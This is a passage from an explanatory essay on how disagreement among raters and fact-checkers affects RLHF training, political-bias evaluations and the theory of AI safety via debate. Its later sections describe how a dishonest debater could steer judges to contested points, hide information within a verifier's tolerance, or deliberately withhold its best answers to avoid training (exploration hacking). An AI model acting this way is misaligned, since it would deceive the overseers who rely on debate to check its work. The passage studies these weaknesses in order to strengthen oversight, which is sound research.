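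Dawid–Skene has the same problem, though it is harder to see. The method assigns a probable answer to every claim, even one that has no single answer, and counts any other verdict as a mistake. If most fact-checkers judged the point behind politicians' statements and one consistently judged the literal words, that one would get a high error rate. A developer who used these error rates to weight verdicts would then count a fact-checker's verdicts less, even though that fact-checker may have made no mistakes.

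Allen and colleagues saw real differences of this kind when they discussed 20 trial articles with their three fact-checkers. They concluded that the disagreements were reasoned rather than the result of misunderstanding or carelessness. The crowd's predictions of whether most of the fact-checkers had rated an article true were 83 percent accurate when the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74 percent accurate when they were not. The divided articles may have been harder to judge, or the majority verdict may have been a less reliable standard for scoring the crowd. Agreement rates alone don't show which explanation is right.

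## What happens to training on human feedback when raters disagree about facts?

When raters disagree about a fact, training on human feedback tends to produce a model that gives the majority's answer almost every time. A 60–40 split among raters can become a 98–2 split in the model's answers. This helps if the minority ratings are random mistakes. But if the minority read the question differently, the model's answer depends on which raters the developer hired, and users can't tell from the answer that the raters disagreed.

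### How 60–40 becomes 98–2

In training on human feedback, a reward model fitted to raters' choices scores the language model's answers. Developers usually start with a language model they have already fine-tuned on example answers and, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes, penalise it for moving away from that starting point.

Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

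P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The predicted probability that a rater prefers one response to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a predicted 50–50 split, and a larger gap gives a more lopsided one. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

Suppose a user asks whether the senator was right that a majority of Americans are conservative, a claim that PolitiFact and the former director of FactCheck.org disagreed about. Answer A says the senator was broadly right, and answer B says the senator was wrong. If 60 percent of raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the answers' reward scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

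The language model then learns to maximise its average score minus β times its distance from the starting model. The distance measure, called KL divergence, grows as the model's probabilities move away from their starting values, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With only two possible answers, the best trade-off is

new odds of A = starting odds of A × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

If the starting odds are equal and β is 0.1, the new odds are e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58 to 1, so the trained model gives answer A about 98 percent of the time.

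With β at 1, the model would give A 60 percent of the time, matching the raters' split. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the raters' odds to the tenth power, so a 55–45 split becomes 88–12 and a 51–49 split becomes 60–40.

The example assumes that the reward model captures the split exactly and that training reaches the best trade-off. It also assumes equal starting odds, but this matters less. If the starting model gave B nine times as often as A, the trained model would still give A about 86 percent of the time. Real reward models score many prompts at once, so the score gap on one prompt also depends on what the model has learned from others. Developers may also rescale the scores, which has the same effect as changing β.

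Many developers discard the split by taking the majority vote of several raters before training, which *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes as standard practice. A 60–40 split then looks the same in the data as a unanimous vote, and the fitted gap can be much larger than 0.41.

Neither formula has a term for whether an answer is true. Suppose there were 100 raters, and the 60 in the majority were judging the senator's general point while the other 40 were judging the literal words. If the developer replaced 20 of the majority with people who judged the literal words, the split would become 40–60. The trained model would then give answer B 98 percent of the time, even though the poll figures had not changed.

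### Random mistakes and stable camps

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) points out that the standard method implicitly treats differing feedback as noisy estimates of one true preference. When that assumption holds, amplifying the majority view helps. If each rater independently has a 60 percent chance of picking the true answer, a majority of 101 raters is right about 98 percent of the time, so the trained model can be far more reliable than any single rater.

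If 60 percent of raters always judge a politician's statement by its general point and 40 percent always judge it by its literal words, the developer can't learn which reading the user wanted by collecting more labels. Even 10,000 raters would only provide a very precise estimate of the 60–40 split. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar distinction between label noise and preference ambiguity, in which several answers may be valid for users with different intentions.

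A single vote count can't distinguish the two cases, because both produce 60 percent for A. To tell them apart, a developer has to follow the same raters across many questions or ask them the same question twice. That is often impossible with existing data. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, datasets typically record the prompt, the answers and the preferred answer, but don't reliably identify the rater.

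*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked at pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. In PRISM, a widely used preference dataset, the median rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of these pairs. In another dataset, PluriHarms, the figure was about a third. Some of these differences may be reasonable, since similar prompts are not identical, but much of the variation is probably noise.

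*TRILOGUE* (2026), a fact-checking test built from spoken dialogues in three languages, has a clearer example of a stable difference between raters. The three annotators who judged the English claims had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.317. Two of them agreed on 91.6 percent of claims, with a kappa of 0.835, while the third called fewer claims false. The test's own labels matched the annotators' combined English verdicts 94.4 percent of the time, because the two who agreed could outvote the third. The 94.4 percent figure alone does not show that one annotator applied a different standard.

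Raters may also accept several answers when the training method allows only one winner. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark AI answers as acceptable or not. Three people judged three answers to each prompt, and at least two answers had majority approval on 79 percent of the 107 prompts. They illustrate the problem with the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, dates from 1963. Training on a single winner would teach the model one date and penalise the other.

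The 79 percent figure is weaker evidence of stable camps than it looks. Participants accepted 65 percent of the answers they saw, and if they had accepted that share at random, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority approval. The researchers also wrote prompts on which people's backgrounds might matter, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary questions. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, because some participants defended a losing answer on coherent local or practical grounds.

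### How often raters disagree

Most disagreement in preference data is not about facts. Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several raters compared each pair of answers. Raters disagreed on 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. In the samples of these disagreements that the researchers read, the most common cause was answer length, which contributed to 38 percent of cases in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2. Errors in an answer contributed to 14 and 24 percent, respectively.

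Zhang and colleagues also found that reward models still score two answers far apart when raters disagree about which is better. One of their models, trained on combined helpfulness scores from 1 to 5, put the answers an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed and 1.22 points apart when they disagreed. The 60–40 example may understate the problem, because the divided vote there produced only a small gap.

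Those datasets are a few years old, but more recent studies have not found that raters agree much better.

| Study | Who rated what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* | Two graduate students, 200 factual claims | Same label on 73% |
| *TRILOGUE* | Annotators of Russian dialogue claims | Same label on 83.8%; kappa 0.71 |
| *TRILOGUE* | Three annotators of English dialogue claims | Kappa 0.32 |
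| *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* | Five raters, chatbot replies | All five agreed on about 25% |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Usually two physicians, 29,511 medical cases | Split on 22.5% |
| Jafari and colleagues | Three psychiatrists, 360 AI answers | Reliability of 0.09 to 0.30 |

Like the figures for fact-checkers, these figures are not comparable with one another. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), for instance, five people had to choose the same point on a scale to count as agreeing.

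The two students in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) disagreed on 27 percent of the claims in a purely factual task, so their average accuracy was at most 86.5 percent. The language model GPT-5 nano agreed with each of them slightly more often than they agreed with each other, and the researchers took this as support for using it as the judge in their experiments. But a model can easily meet this standard while being wrong about a good share of the claims.

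In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked 475 crowdworkers to check sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model, then compared the ratings with an answer key. Individual ratings matched the key 75.1 percent of the time, and the majority of about five ratings matched it 80.6 percent of the time. If the raters' errors had been independent, a majority of five would have matched it about 90 percent of the time. The researchers counted ties as "inaccurate", which may have lowered the majority's accuracy slightly, but most of the shortfall probably comes from sentences that misled many raters at once. A reward model trained on such votes would learn those shared mistakes as if they were correct.

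Developers could get more consistent labels from AI raters. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) found that three AI models given the same written rules were unanimous about harmful conversations more often than three people were. AI judges tend to share errors, so their agreement is better evidence that they apply the rules consistently than that they apply them correctly.

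### Physicians and psychiatrists

Hiring specialists doesn't remove the disagreement. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, physicians judged whether an AI's answer met a stated criterion, such as seeking enough context from the patient. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases. The physicians judged that the answer met the criterion 77 percent of the time. Together, these figures put kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, at a little under 0.4.

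The identity of the physician explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in judgements, so differences between strict and lenient doctors don't seem to account for much of the disagreement. Another 82 percent was specific to the case and remained unexplained. Some of that may be noise, but no physician judged the same case twice, so it is impossible to tell from the data how much.

Physicians disagreed more often when a prompt lacked information than when the medical evidence was unsettled. They split 28.0 percent of the time on prompts that a separate group of physicians had marked as lacking context or ambiguously worded. On prompts whose only uncertainty was medical, they split 13.4 percent of the time, almost the same as the 13.2 percent for prompts with no uncertainty. Perhaps physicians can agree that a good answer should admit when the medical evidence is uncertain, but imagine different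 patients when a question is vague. This fits the evidence that fact-checkers often disagree because they are answering different questions. However, these categories explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found that expert raters differed from one another in fairly consistent ways. Three psychiatrists used the same scoring guide to rate AI answers to invented mental health messages. Their reliability was between 0.09 and 0.30, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.4 is a common minimum for acceptable reliability. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could do the most damage, and least about ADHD.

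The three psychiatrists' scores differed consistently, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, they described different priorities, including putting safety first, keeping the person engaged, and paying attention to culture. Adding more psychiatrists with the same priorities would not have brought the scores closer together, and averaging the scores could reward an answer that none of the three would have given. Three people are too few to show how common such differences in priorities are, and the psychiatrists were judging quality and safety rather than facts.

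### Fact-checkers' verdicts as the answer key

Developers can avoid some of these problems by taking their labels from professional fact-checkers. In *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023) describe an early test, built at Google, that uses 20,871 claims checked by members of the International Fact-Checking Network. It measures how often a model's answer matches the published verdict. They define trusted source alignment as a model's tendency to agree with trusted publishers when a matter is uncertain or controversial, and they note that trusted publishers make mistakes too.

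Sixty percent of the verdicts were "false", 8 percent were "true" and 32 percent were something else, such as a mixture of true and false statements or an outdated truth. The main test used only the claims rated true or false. A model that always answered "false" would have matched the verdicts on 88 percent of those claims, so Bashlovkina and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy on true claims with its accuracy on false ones. By this measure, the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 scored 80 percent and the smallest scored 51 percent, about the same as guessing.

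They tested the remaining 32 percent of claims by asking a second model whether the first model's written answer agreed with the fact-check. The second model judged that it did between 36 and 58 percent of the time, depending on how they worded the question. One of these claims was that 19.2 million people in the UK had declined a first COVID-19 vaccine. The fact-checkers called this an overestimate, partly because it included many children who had never been offered one. A label of "true" or "false" would leave out this explanation, which is the useful part.

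Later datasets have often kept the simple labels. Altuncu and colleagues describe MCFEND, a 2024 collection of 23,789 fact-checks in Chinese from 14 organisations, which reduces every verdict to "real" or "fake". They also cite research showing that most fact-checking datasets concentrate on claims that the evidence definitely supports or refutes.

Dropping the verdicts between "true" and "false" removes the claims on which fact-checkers agree least. A model's score then measures its performance only on the easier claims, and a model trained on the remaining labels gets no examples where the best answer is "partly true".

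Merging verdicts can usefully remove some disagreements between fact-checkers. Bashlovkina and colleagues labelled a claim false if the word "false" appeared anywhere in the verdict. Under that rule, PolitiFact's Mostly False would become false, so Snopes and PolitiFact would agree about the congressional pay rise. But the model wouldn't learn that PolitiFact had found some truth in the claim.

When "disputed" is merged into another label, the choice of label can matter more than the loss of detail. Jain and colleagues let their crowdworkers answer "disputed" but counted it as "inaccurate", and they told raters that a claim is accurate only if no reputable evidence contradicts it. In NewsBench, Wilde and colleagues told their experts to mark legitimately disputed claims true. The same contested claim could therefore count as inaccurate in one dataset and true in the other, even if every rater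 understood the evidence the same way. A developer who combined the two datasets would be training on conflicting labels caused by different labelling rules.

### What developers tell their models to do

Developers also write rules for politically disputed questions. The relevant principle in OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, is "Seek the truth together". OpenAI summarises it as defaulting to objectivity while being willing to explore any topic from any perspective. According to the passage quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, the assistant should focus on factual accuracy while "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources". Many of the spec's defaults are adjustable, and OpenAI (2025) acknowledges in the October 2025 version that they won't suit all users and contexts.

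This advice is sensible for the senator's claim, since a model can report the poll figures and explain both readings. It is harder to follow when people dispute whether a viewpoint is significant or wrong, because the model, or whoever trains it, must first decide whether the question is settled.

OpenAI's published test of political bias does not measure whether the facts are right. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each topic worded from five political angles. Another AI model grades the answers for five faults:

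- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate viewpoints exist
- refusing to answer without a valid reason

An answer could avoid all five and still misreport a poll. OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than its earlier models, and that emotionally charged prompts produced the most bias.

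OpenAI also tests compliance with the whole Model Spec, including its sections on honesty. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports compliance on 596 prompts ranging from 72 percent for GPT-4o to 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking. An AI grader scores each answer five times, and the median is the final score. This removes some random variation but doesn't correct a consistent misreading by the grader. To check the grader, people labelled a sample of answers and investigated each disagreement, allowing that the human label might be wrong.

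Anthropic puts more emphasis on equal treatment. The company says in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that it trains its model Claude to treat political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and rigour, and also instructs it to do so in the text that accompanies every conversation on its website. A model scores poorly on the company's test if it defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 96 percent.

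Graders can disagree about what equal treatment means. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when the company repeated an earlier version of its political bias test with GPT-5 as the grader, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of answers in which one sounded helpful but had not done what the user asked.

Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that a model focused on accuracy can look biased when the facts favour one side. American developers have a commercial reason to care about both, because an executive order of July 2025 barred federal agencies from buying AI systems that sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to "ideological agendas" (Fortune, 2025). Disagreement about which answer is accurate could therefore lead to disputes over which developers may sell to the government.

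### How many training questions are contested?

Most questions people ask a chatbot probably don't have contested answers, and training on human feedback can work much as intended for those questions. I think this is a good reply to the more alarming reading of the 98 percent figure. The evidence for it is indirect, though, because these studies measure how often raters split or models show bias, not what share of questions have contested answers.

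OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers show any sign of political bias, partly because politically slanted questions are rare. This supports the reply, but a neutral answer to a disputed question would count as unbiased, so the share of disputed questions could be much higher than 0.01 percent. Many disputed claims also have nothing to do with party politics.

Multiplying Zhang and colleagues' results gives a rough estimate of how often raters disagree about facts in preference data. Raters diverged on 39 percent of MultiPref pairs, and errors played a part in 14 percent of those disagreements, or 5.5 percent of all pairs. The same calculation gives 5.8 percent for HelpSteer2. Contested facts are probably rarer than this, because the errors include garbled output and plain mistakes that some raters missed. But the estimate leaves out any contested claim on which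 the few raters happened to agree.

The share is probably higher in specialist fields. In the part of HealthBench with uncertainty labels, 28 percent of cases came from prompts whose only uncertainty was genuine medical ambiguity, and another 40 percent came from prompts with missing or unclear information. HealthBench is not a random sample of medical questions, but people often ask AI systems about health. Borgohain and Mariathas cite an OpenAI figure that health accounts for more than 5 percent of all ChatGPT messages.

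A developer could directly measure the share of questions that have a single answer by asking raters whether each question has one before they answer it, but the raters may disagree about that too. In *TRILOGUE*, the label for claims with too little evidence to decide was much less stable in English and Kazakh than the label "true". When annotators rejected the insufficient-evidence label, they usually chose a definite verdict instead.

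## What do theoretical guarantees for AI debate assume about the judge?

Theoretical guarantees for AI debate assume that the judge correctly answers the small questions on which debates end. If the judge does, two competing AI systems can lead the judge to the truth about questions far too large for the judge to check. Later models of debate allow the judge to answer inconsistently or be wrong about a limited share of questions. Their guarantees are much weaker when judges share a mistake or when a question has no single answer.

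### Counting primes with a weak judge

Irving and colleagues based their original argument on an analogy with complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, that reads a statement and outputs "true" or "false". H must run in polynomial time, which roughly means that its running time stays practical as statements get longer. With H as the judge and perfect play on both sides, debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a practical amount of memory, however long it takes.

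One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice correctly claims that there are 78,498 primes below one million. She must also say how many are in the lower half of the range. If her total were wrong, her count for at least one half would be wrong too, because the two counts must add up to the total. The other debater, Bob, would point to the half with the wrong count, Alice would split it again, and after about 20 rounds they would be arguing about a single number. H only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime. Since Alice told the truth, Bob has no real error to point to, and she wins.

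Now suppose the judge wrongly believes that 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13). This judge is wrong about only one number in a million. But if Alice gives the correct total, Bob can steer the debate to 91, where the judge will rule against her. She can win only by claiming 78,499. Training would therefore teach the debaters the wrong total, and making them more capable would not fix the error.

Irving and colleagues recognised that human judges might have problems of this kind. People tend to evaluate arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, and debate works only if the judge's ability is above some threshold. Whether people meet it is an empirical question.

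A small experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" shows how debate can make a judge much more accurate overall but concentrate its remaining errors where a liar can exploit them. An image classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9 percent of the time when two programs chose them in a debate. The errors on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the successful lies in debate clustered on the digits 8 and 9. The researchers thought this was probably because debaters could reveal only pixels with ink, so an honest debater could not point to the blank space where an 8 would have a line.

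### A judge who answers at random

The 2018 protocol also has trouble with steps that involve chance. A dishonest debater could choose a convenient outcome at every step, so that each outcome looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. This matters when the judges are human, because they don't all give the same answer.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that anyone can consult in one step. Each question has a fixed probability of getting a yes, and every answer is an independent random draw, even when the same question is repeated.

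They give the example of an AI that drafts a long legal contract. People would have to judge every passage to be sure that the contract is sound, which is too expensive to do for each training example. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains the basic protocol in three steps:

1. One AI writes out its whole chain of reasoning, including a prediction of what a human would say wherever the reasoning needs human judgement.
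2. The other AI points to one step that it considers wrong.
3. A human checks that step, and the result decides the debate.

When the judge's answers are random, the first AI predicts a probability instead, for example that 60 percent of people would accept a clause. Each AI then supplies a random number, and the two numbers together determine which answer the rest of the argument uses, so neither AI can pick the answer that suits it. If the second AI disputes the 60 percent, the verifier repeatedly asks people the question and compares the result with the prediction.

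The number of human answers needed does not grow with the length of the contract, but it can still be very large. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the protocol with its constants, which depend on K, a measure of how strongly the final answer reacts to changes in the judges' probabilities. If K is 1, settling one dispute takes on the order of 20 million human answers. Constants in proofs are often larger than necessary, so a practical version might need far fewer.

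The oracle can represent some kinds of disagreement. If 60 percent of fact-checkers would call a claim true, and a developer picks a new fact-checker at random for each query, the answers are independent draws. But the guarantee covers only questions that a full human review would answer "yes" more than two-thirds or less than one-third of the time. If the final answer is also split 60–40, the theorem does not apply.

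Brown-Cohen and colleagues define correctness by human judgement, so their proof shows only that debate can reach the verdict of a very long, careful human review with a fraction of the work. The proof also assumes that the AI can write out reasoning that people could have checked step by step. If the reviewers would all make the same mistake, debate will reproduce it. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols with a single AI instead of two, but these have the same problem because they also rely on an oracle.

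### Arguments that survive a weak point

An argument that people can check step by step may be too long even for an AI to write out. The debaters then have to repeatedly split the problem into smaller parts instead of writing out the whole argument. A dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting a problem so that at least one part must be wrong but neither side can tell which. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* calls this the obfuscated arguments problem.

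Prover–estimator debate, a 2025 protocol, is meant to reduce this problem. A prover splits a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each one a probability instead of finding the false one. The guarantee requires the argument to be stable, which roughly means that small changes in these probabilities cannot change the main answer much. According to UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, the protocol relies on multiple independent pieces of evidence for this stability. Stability would help with some contested claims. If five independent sources support a conclusion, judges can disagree about one of them without changing the result.

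However, UK AISI expects most real problems to have at least one unstable point. For instance, a debater may have to spell out what the question means before presenting any evidence, and a mistake in that step could invalidate everything that follows. The senator's claim about conservatives has such a point, because the verdict depends on whether the judge takes "majority" literally. The proofs assume that everyone knows where the unstable points are, which UK AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

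It can also be hard to tell whether evidence is independent. For example, an AI could present ten sources that all repeat one original report. Judges' biases are highly correlated, both over time and between judges.

If a problem has no perfect answer, the current theorems guarantee nothing. In UK AISI's words, "the debate could output anything". UK AISI suggests looking for a weaker guarantee of honesty, under which debate would return the model's best guess. Such a guarantee would suit many contested claims better than a guarantee of correctness, but there is no agreed formal definition of honesty yet.

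### Letting one debater overrule the judge

A more direct approach is to assume that the judge makes some mistakes and design the debate around them. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, models the judge as a function

H : X → ΔY

X is the set of possible questions, Y is the set of possible answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over Y. For each question, H gives the probability of each answer, such as 60 percent "yes" and 40 percent "no".

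Debate is a shortcut for a full review process that consults H far too often to be affordable. The theory usually assumes that this full process would give a safe answer. That is a strong assumption, because the process would have to ask enough questions to average out random errors and also find other questions to ask wherever people are systematically wrong. Irving considers it more realistic that the process would be safe if people made no errors, or only random ones, but is unsafe with real people. He then looks for a protocol that needs only the following assumption:

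H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ.

Irving's protocol does not require anyone to know which questions the judge gets wrong. Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false. Bob chooses a rule that marks up to a fraction ε of questions. When the judge is asked a marked question, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

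This protects against errors in Alice's favour, though it seems unfair to her. If ε is 1 percent, Bob could use his allowance to correct the answers that people get wrong. If Alice can win even then, she would also have won before a judge who made no mistakes. If both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice wins if and only if her statement has an argument that survives an ε-fraction of errors.

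The drawback is that Alice can no longer prove some true statements. In the prime-counting example, Bob could defeat any claim of an exact total, including the correct one, by overwriting the answer for a single number. If ε were 1 percent and every number below a million counted equally, he could overwrite 10,000 answers. Alice could still defend the claim that there are at least 68,000 primes, because Bob could not remove enough primes to make it false.

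Bob's rule is also too large to write down in full. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins and asking Cliff whether he would reject a particular question. The developer resets Cliff after each query and tests him on sample questions to make sure he does not reject too many. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving does not fully solve this problem.

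### Which questions does ε count?

The protocol is incomplete until someone specifies μ, the distribution of questions. It could be the natural distribution of questions people normally face, or the distribution of questions that trained debaters choose to put to the judge. The two could be very different. People might be wrong about only 1 percent of ordinary questions, but if debaters steer most of their final questions into that 1 percent, the judge will be wrong most of the time. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

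In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment when many important questions have no ground truth. Irving gave two partial solutions. For some questions, developers could compare ordinary judges' answers with the more accurate answers of a larger team with more expertise and time, which gives some idea of ε if μ is known. Otherwise, they could raise ε until debate stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving acknowledged that this second method sets ε by what is competitive rather than by what is safe.

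Disagreement between judges can answer half of Wei Dai's objection, because it sets a minimum error rate. If two judges disagree on 10 percent of questions that each have one correct answer, a developer can reject an ε of 1 percent for at least one of them without knowing any of the answers. But safety depends on the maximum error rate, which agreement between judges cannot establish. Larger expert teams may not solve the problem, because when physicians or psychiatrists disagree, it is not obvious whose judgments a developer should treat as more accurate.

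Wei Dai raised a second concern. Suppose the judge could correctly say whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. Bob could overwrite every relevant answer about that program while affecting only a tiny fraction of all possible questions. Alice would then lose unless she could prove her case without the judge. The same could happen with a narrow factual question. What people know about mental health beds in Iowa is a very small part of human knowledge, so Bob could discard all of it and stay well within his allowance. Irving's reply addressed how to set ε but not this example.

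### Fifty small points

An illustration with invented numbers shows how a small rate of disagreement can affect debate. Suppose 2 percent of the small points on which a debate could end are contested, and an honest argument rests on 50 independent points. The probability that at least one of them is contested is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

If the point to be judged were chosen at random, it would be contested only 2 percent of the time. But a dishonest debater who can predict where judges disagree could steer towards a contested point in the 64 percent of debates that contain one. If judges are wrong on contested points half the time, the honest debater would lose 32 percent of debates, compared with 1 percent under random selection.

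Longer arguments are more likely to contain a contested point. If 2 percent of points are contested, an argument with 200 independent points has about a 98 percent chance of containing at least one. For a 50-point argument to have only a 10 percent chance, the share of contested points would have to fall to about 0.2 percent.

These figures hold only if the points are independent. Contested points probably cluster, because many steps may rely on the same vague word or disputed source. Fewer arguments would then contain a contested point, but those that did would often contain several.

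The guarantees also depend on a rule that a debater who loses one point loses the whole debate. Irving and colleagues wanted this rule because it lets a short debate stand in for a very large argument. A debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's points, whereas competitive debaters normally have to answer all of them. In a stable argument, by contrast, an honest debater's conclusion could survive the loss of one contested point.

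### Does a smaller question settle the dispute?

Breaking a claim into parts often helps. Debaters arguing about Senator Klobuchar's statement on mental healthcare could narrow their dispute to the number of public beds in Iowa, which the judge could look up.

Debate helps less in the Ben Carson case, the dispute over a post that paraphrased his column. The debaters could quickly establish what the column said, which would narrow the dispute to whom the word "anyone" covered. The text contains no smaller fact that settles this, so the judge would have to choose a reading, as Snopes and PolitiFact did.

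Judges who agree on every part of a claim can also disagree about how to combine the parts, as Snopes and PolitiFact did over the congressional pay rise. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. This works when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but whether it works in general is unclear.

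Ambiguous questions can give a dishonest debater an advantage. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 debates in which an AI judge had chosen the wrong answer to a question from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In six of them, the question itself was ambiguous and the dishonest debater interpreted it to support its own answer. This is a small sample of one judge's errors, but it suggests that a question's wording can affect the judge's decision even when the test has an official answer key.

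Researchers proposed cross-examination after finding that human debaters could win through ambiguous language. It uses a copy of a debater saved earlier in the debate, much like Cliff. The opponent can ask the copy what a statement meant, which makes it harder for the debater to change the meaning later. Human experiments can't fully reproduce this because nobody can save a person's state of mind. UK AISI notes that recent human experiments, such as Michael and colleagues', have not used cross-examination. Cross-examination also clarifies only the debaters' words, so it could establish what Alice meant by "anyone" but not what Carson meant.

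The 2018 proposal includes another option that suits contested claims better. Debaters choose their own answers, so one could argue that the question has no definite answer. The judge should reward this only if the debater shows that the uncertainty is justified. In the Carson case, a debater could answer that the post is accurate on one reading and inaccurate on another, and the opponent would have to show that one of the readings is clearly wrong.

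Deciding how readily to accept such answers is difficult. If debaters could always win by pleading ignorance, debate would be useless, but developers would notice. They might not notice the opposite problem, where a debater should have admitted ignorance but the opponent could not win by pointing this out. Experiments that assign one debater to "true" and the other to "false" don't allow either to plead ignorance.

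### When judges share a mistake

Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of several judges if one judge is not good enough. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata predict that a majority vote will preserve an error that most jurors share. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris and colleagues also show that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and they propose diverse juries as a possible remedy. In Voudouris and colleagues' view, what matters is how judges perform on the worst questions a debater could lead them to. Carro and colleagues say that their own experiments tested only average performance. Even a judge with an excellent record on a random sample of claims might therefore be unsafe in a debate.

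Diversity is hard to achieve with AI jurors, whose errors tend to be correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports an extreme case in which the correlation within juries made up of a single Qwen3 model was between 0.94 and 0.97, which makes such a jury hardly more useful than one juror.

### A correct verdict from selected facts

A judge who always reaches the correct verdict may still come away with a misleading picture. Holland and colleagues point out that a debater can often win with many different sets of true statements and can choose among them. Someone arguing that the senator was wrong about conservatives could emphasise that 60 percent of people did not call themselves conservative, or could add that conservatives were still the largest group. Both statements are true, but the first alone leaves a different impression from the two together.

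Holland and colleagues demonstrate the problem mathematically in the protocol with random answers. The verifier rejects a predicted probability only if it is off by more than a set tolerance, which is about 0.17 percentage points when K is 1. A debater can shift its predictions within that tolerance and still win. Each shift conveys very little information about a separate, hidden matter, but the total the debater can convey grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for deviations that persist across several rounds, which limits the particular strategy they studied but gives the verifier more work.

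Fact-checkers such as PolitiFact mark speakers down for using true facts selectively. But an AI judge or human rater who only has to say which answer is correct has no reason to penalise this. Irving and colleagues would instruct the judge to punish misleading statements when the opponent exposes them, but judges who disagree about how much an omission matters would apply that instruction differently.

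### From a theorem to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from UK AISI, outlines one for an AI system that does alignment research inside an organisation. The sketch treats this as a low-stakes setting, in which a few mistakes are acceptable and developers can keep training the system while it works. It also assumes a solution to exploration hacking, in which a debater deliberately avoids its best answers so that training cannot reinforce them. UK AISI's research agenda cites the sketch when it says every existing debate protocol is insufficient in some way.

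Irving says systematic human error is one of the sketch's weak points. A few scattered mistakes may do little damage, but judges who share a bias will make the same mistake on every question of a certain kind. Alignment research may be especially vulnerable because it includes many of the fuzzy tasks on which, according to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, human approval does not indicate correctness. Irving worries in particular that people "love to be optimistic" about new safety schemes. If every reviewer is too generous, even an unlimited human review would approve a bad scheme, and so would a perfect debate protocol, which reaches the same verdict with less work.

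## Does AI debate help people judge disputed claims?

In two experiments, AI debate helped ordinary people move towards answers that researchers treated as settled. Neither experiment shows how debate affects people's judgments when experts disagree, because the researchers needed an answer key to score those judgments and left out questions without one. In this research, a "controversial" claim is usually one that the public disputes but experts do not.

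### How researchers choose the questions

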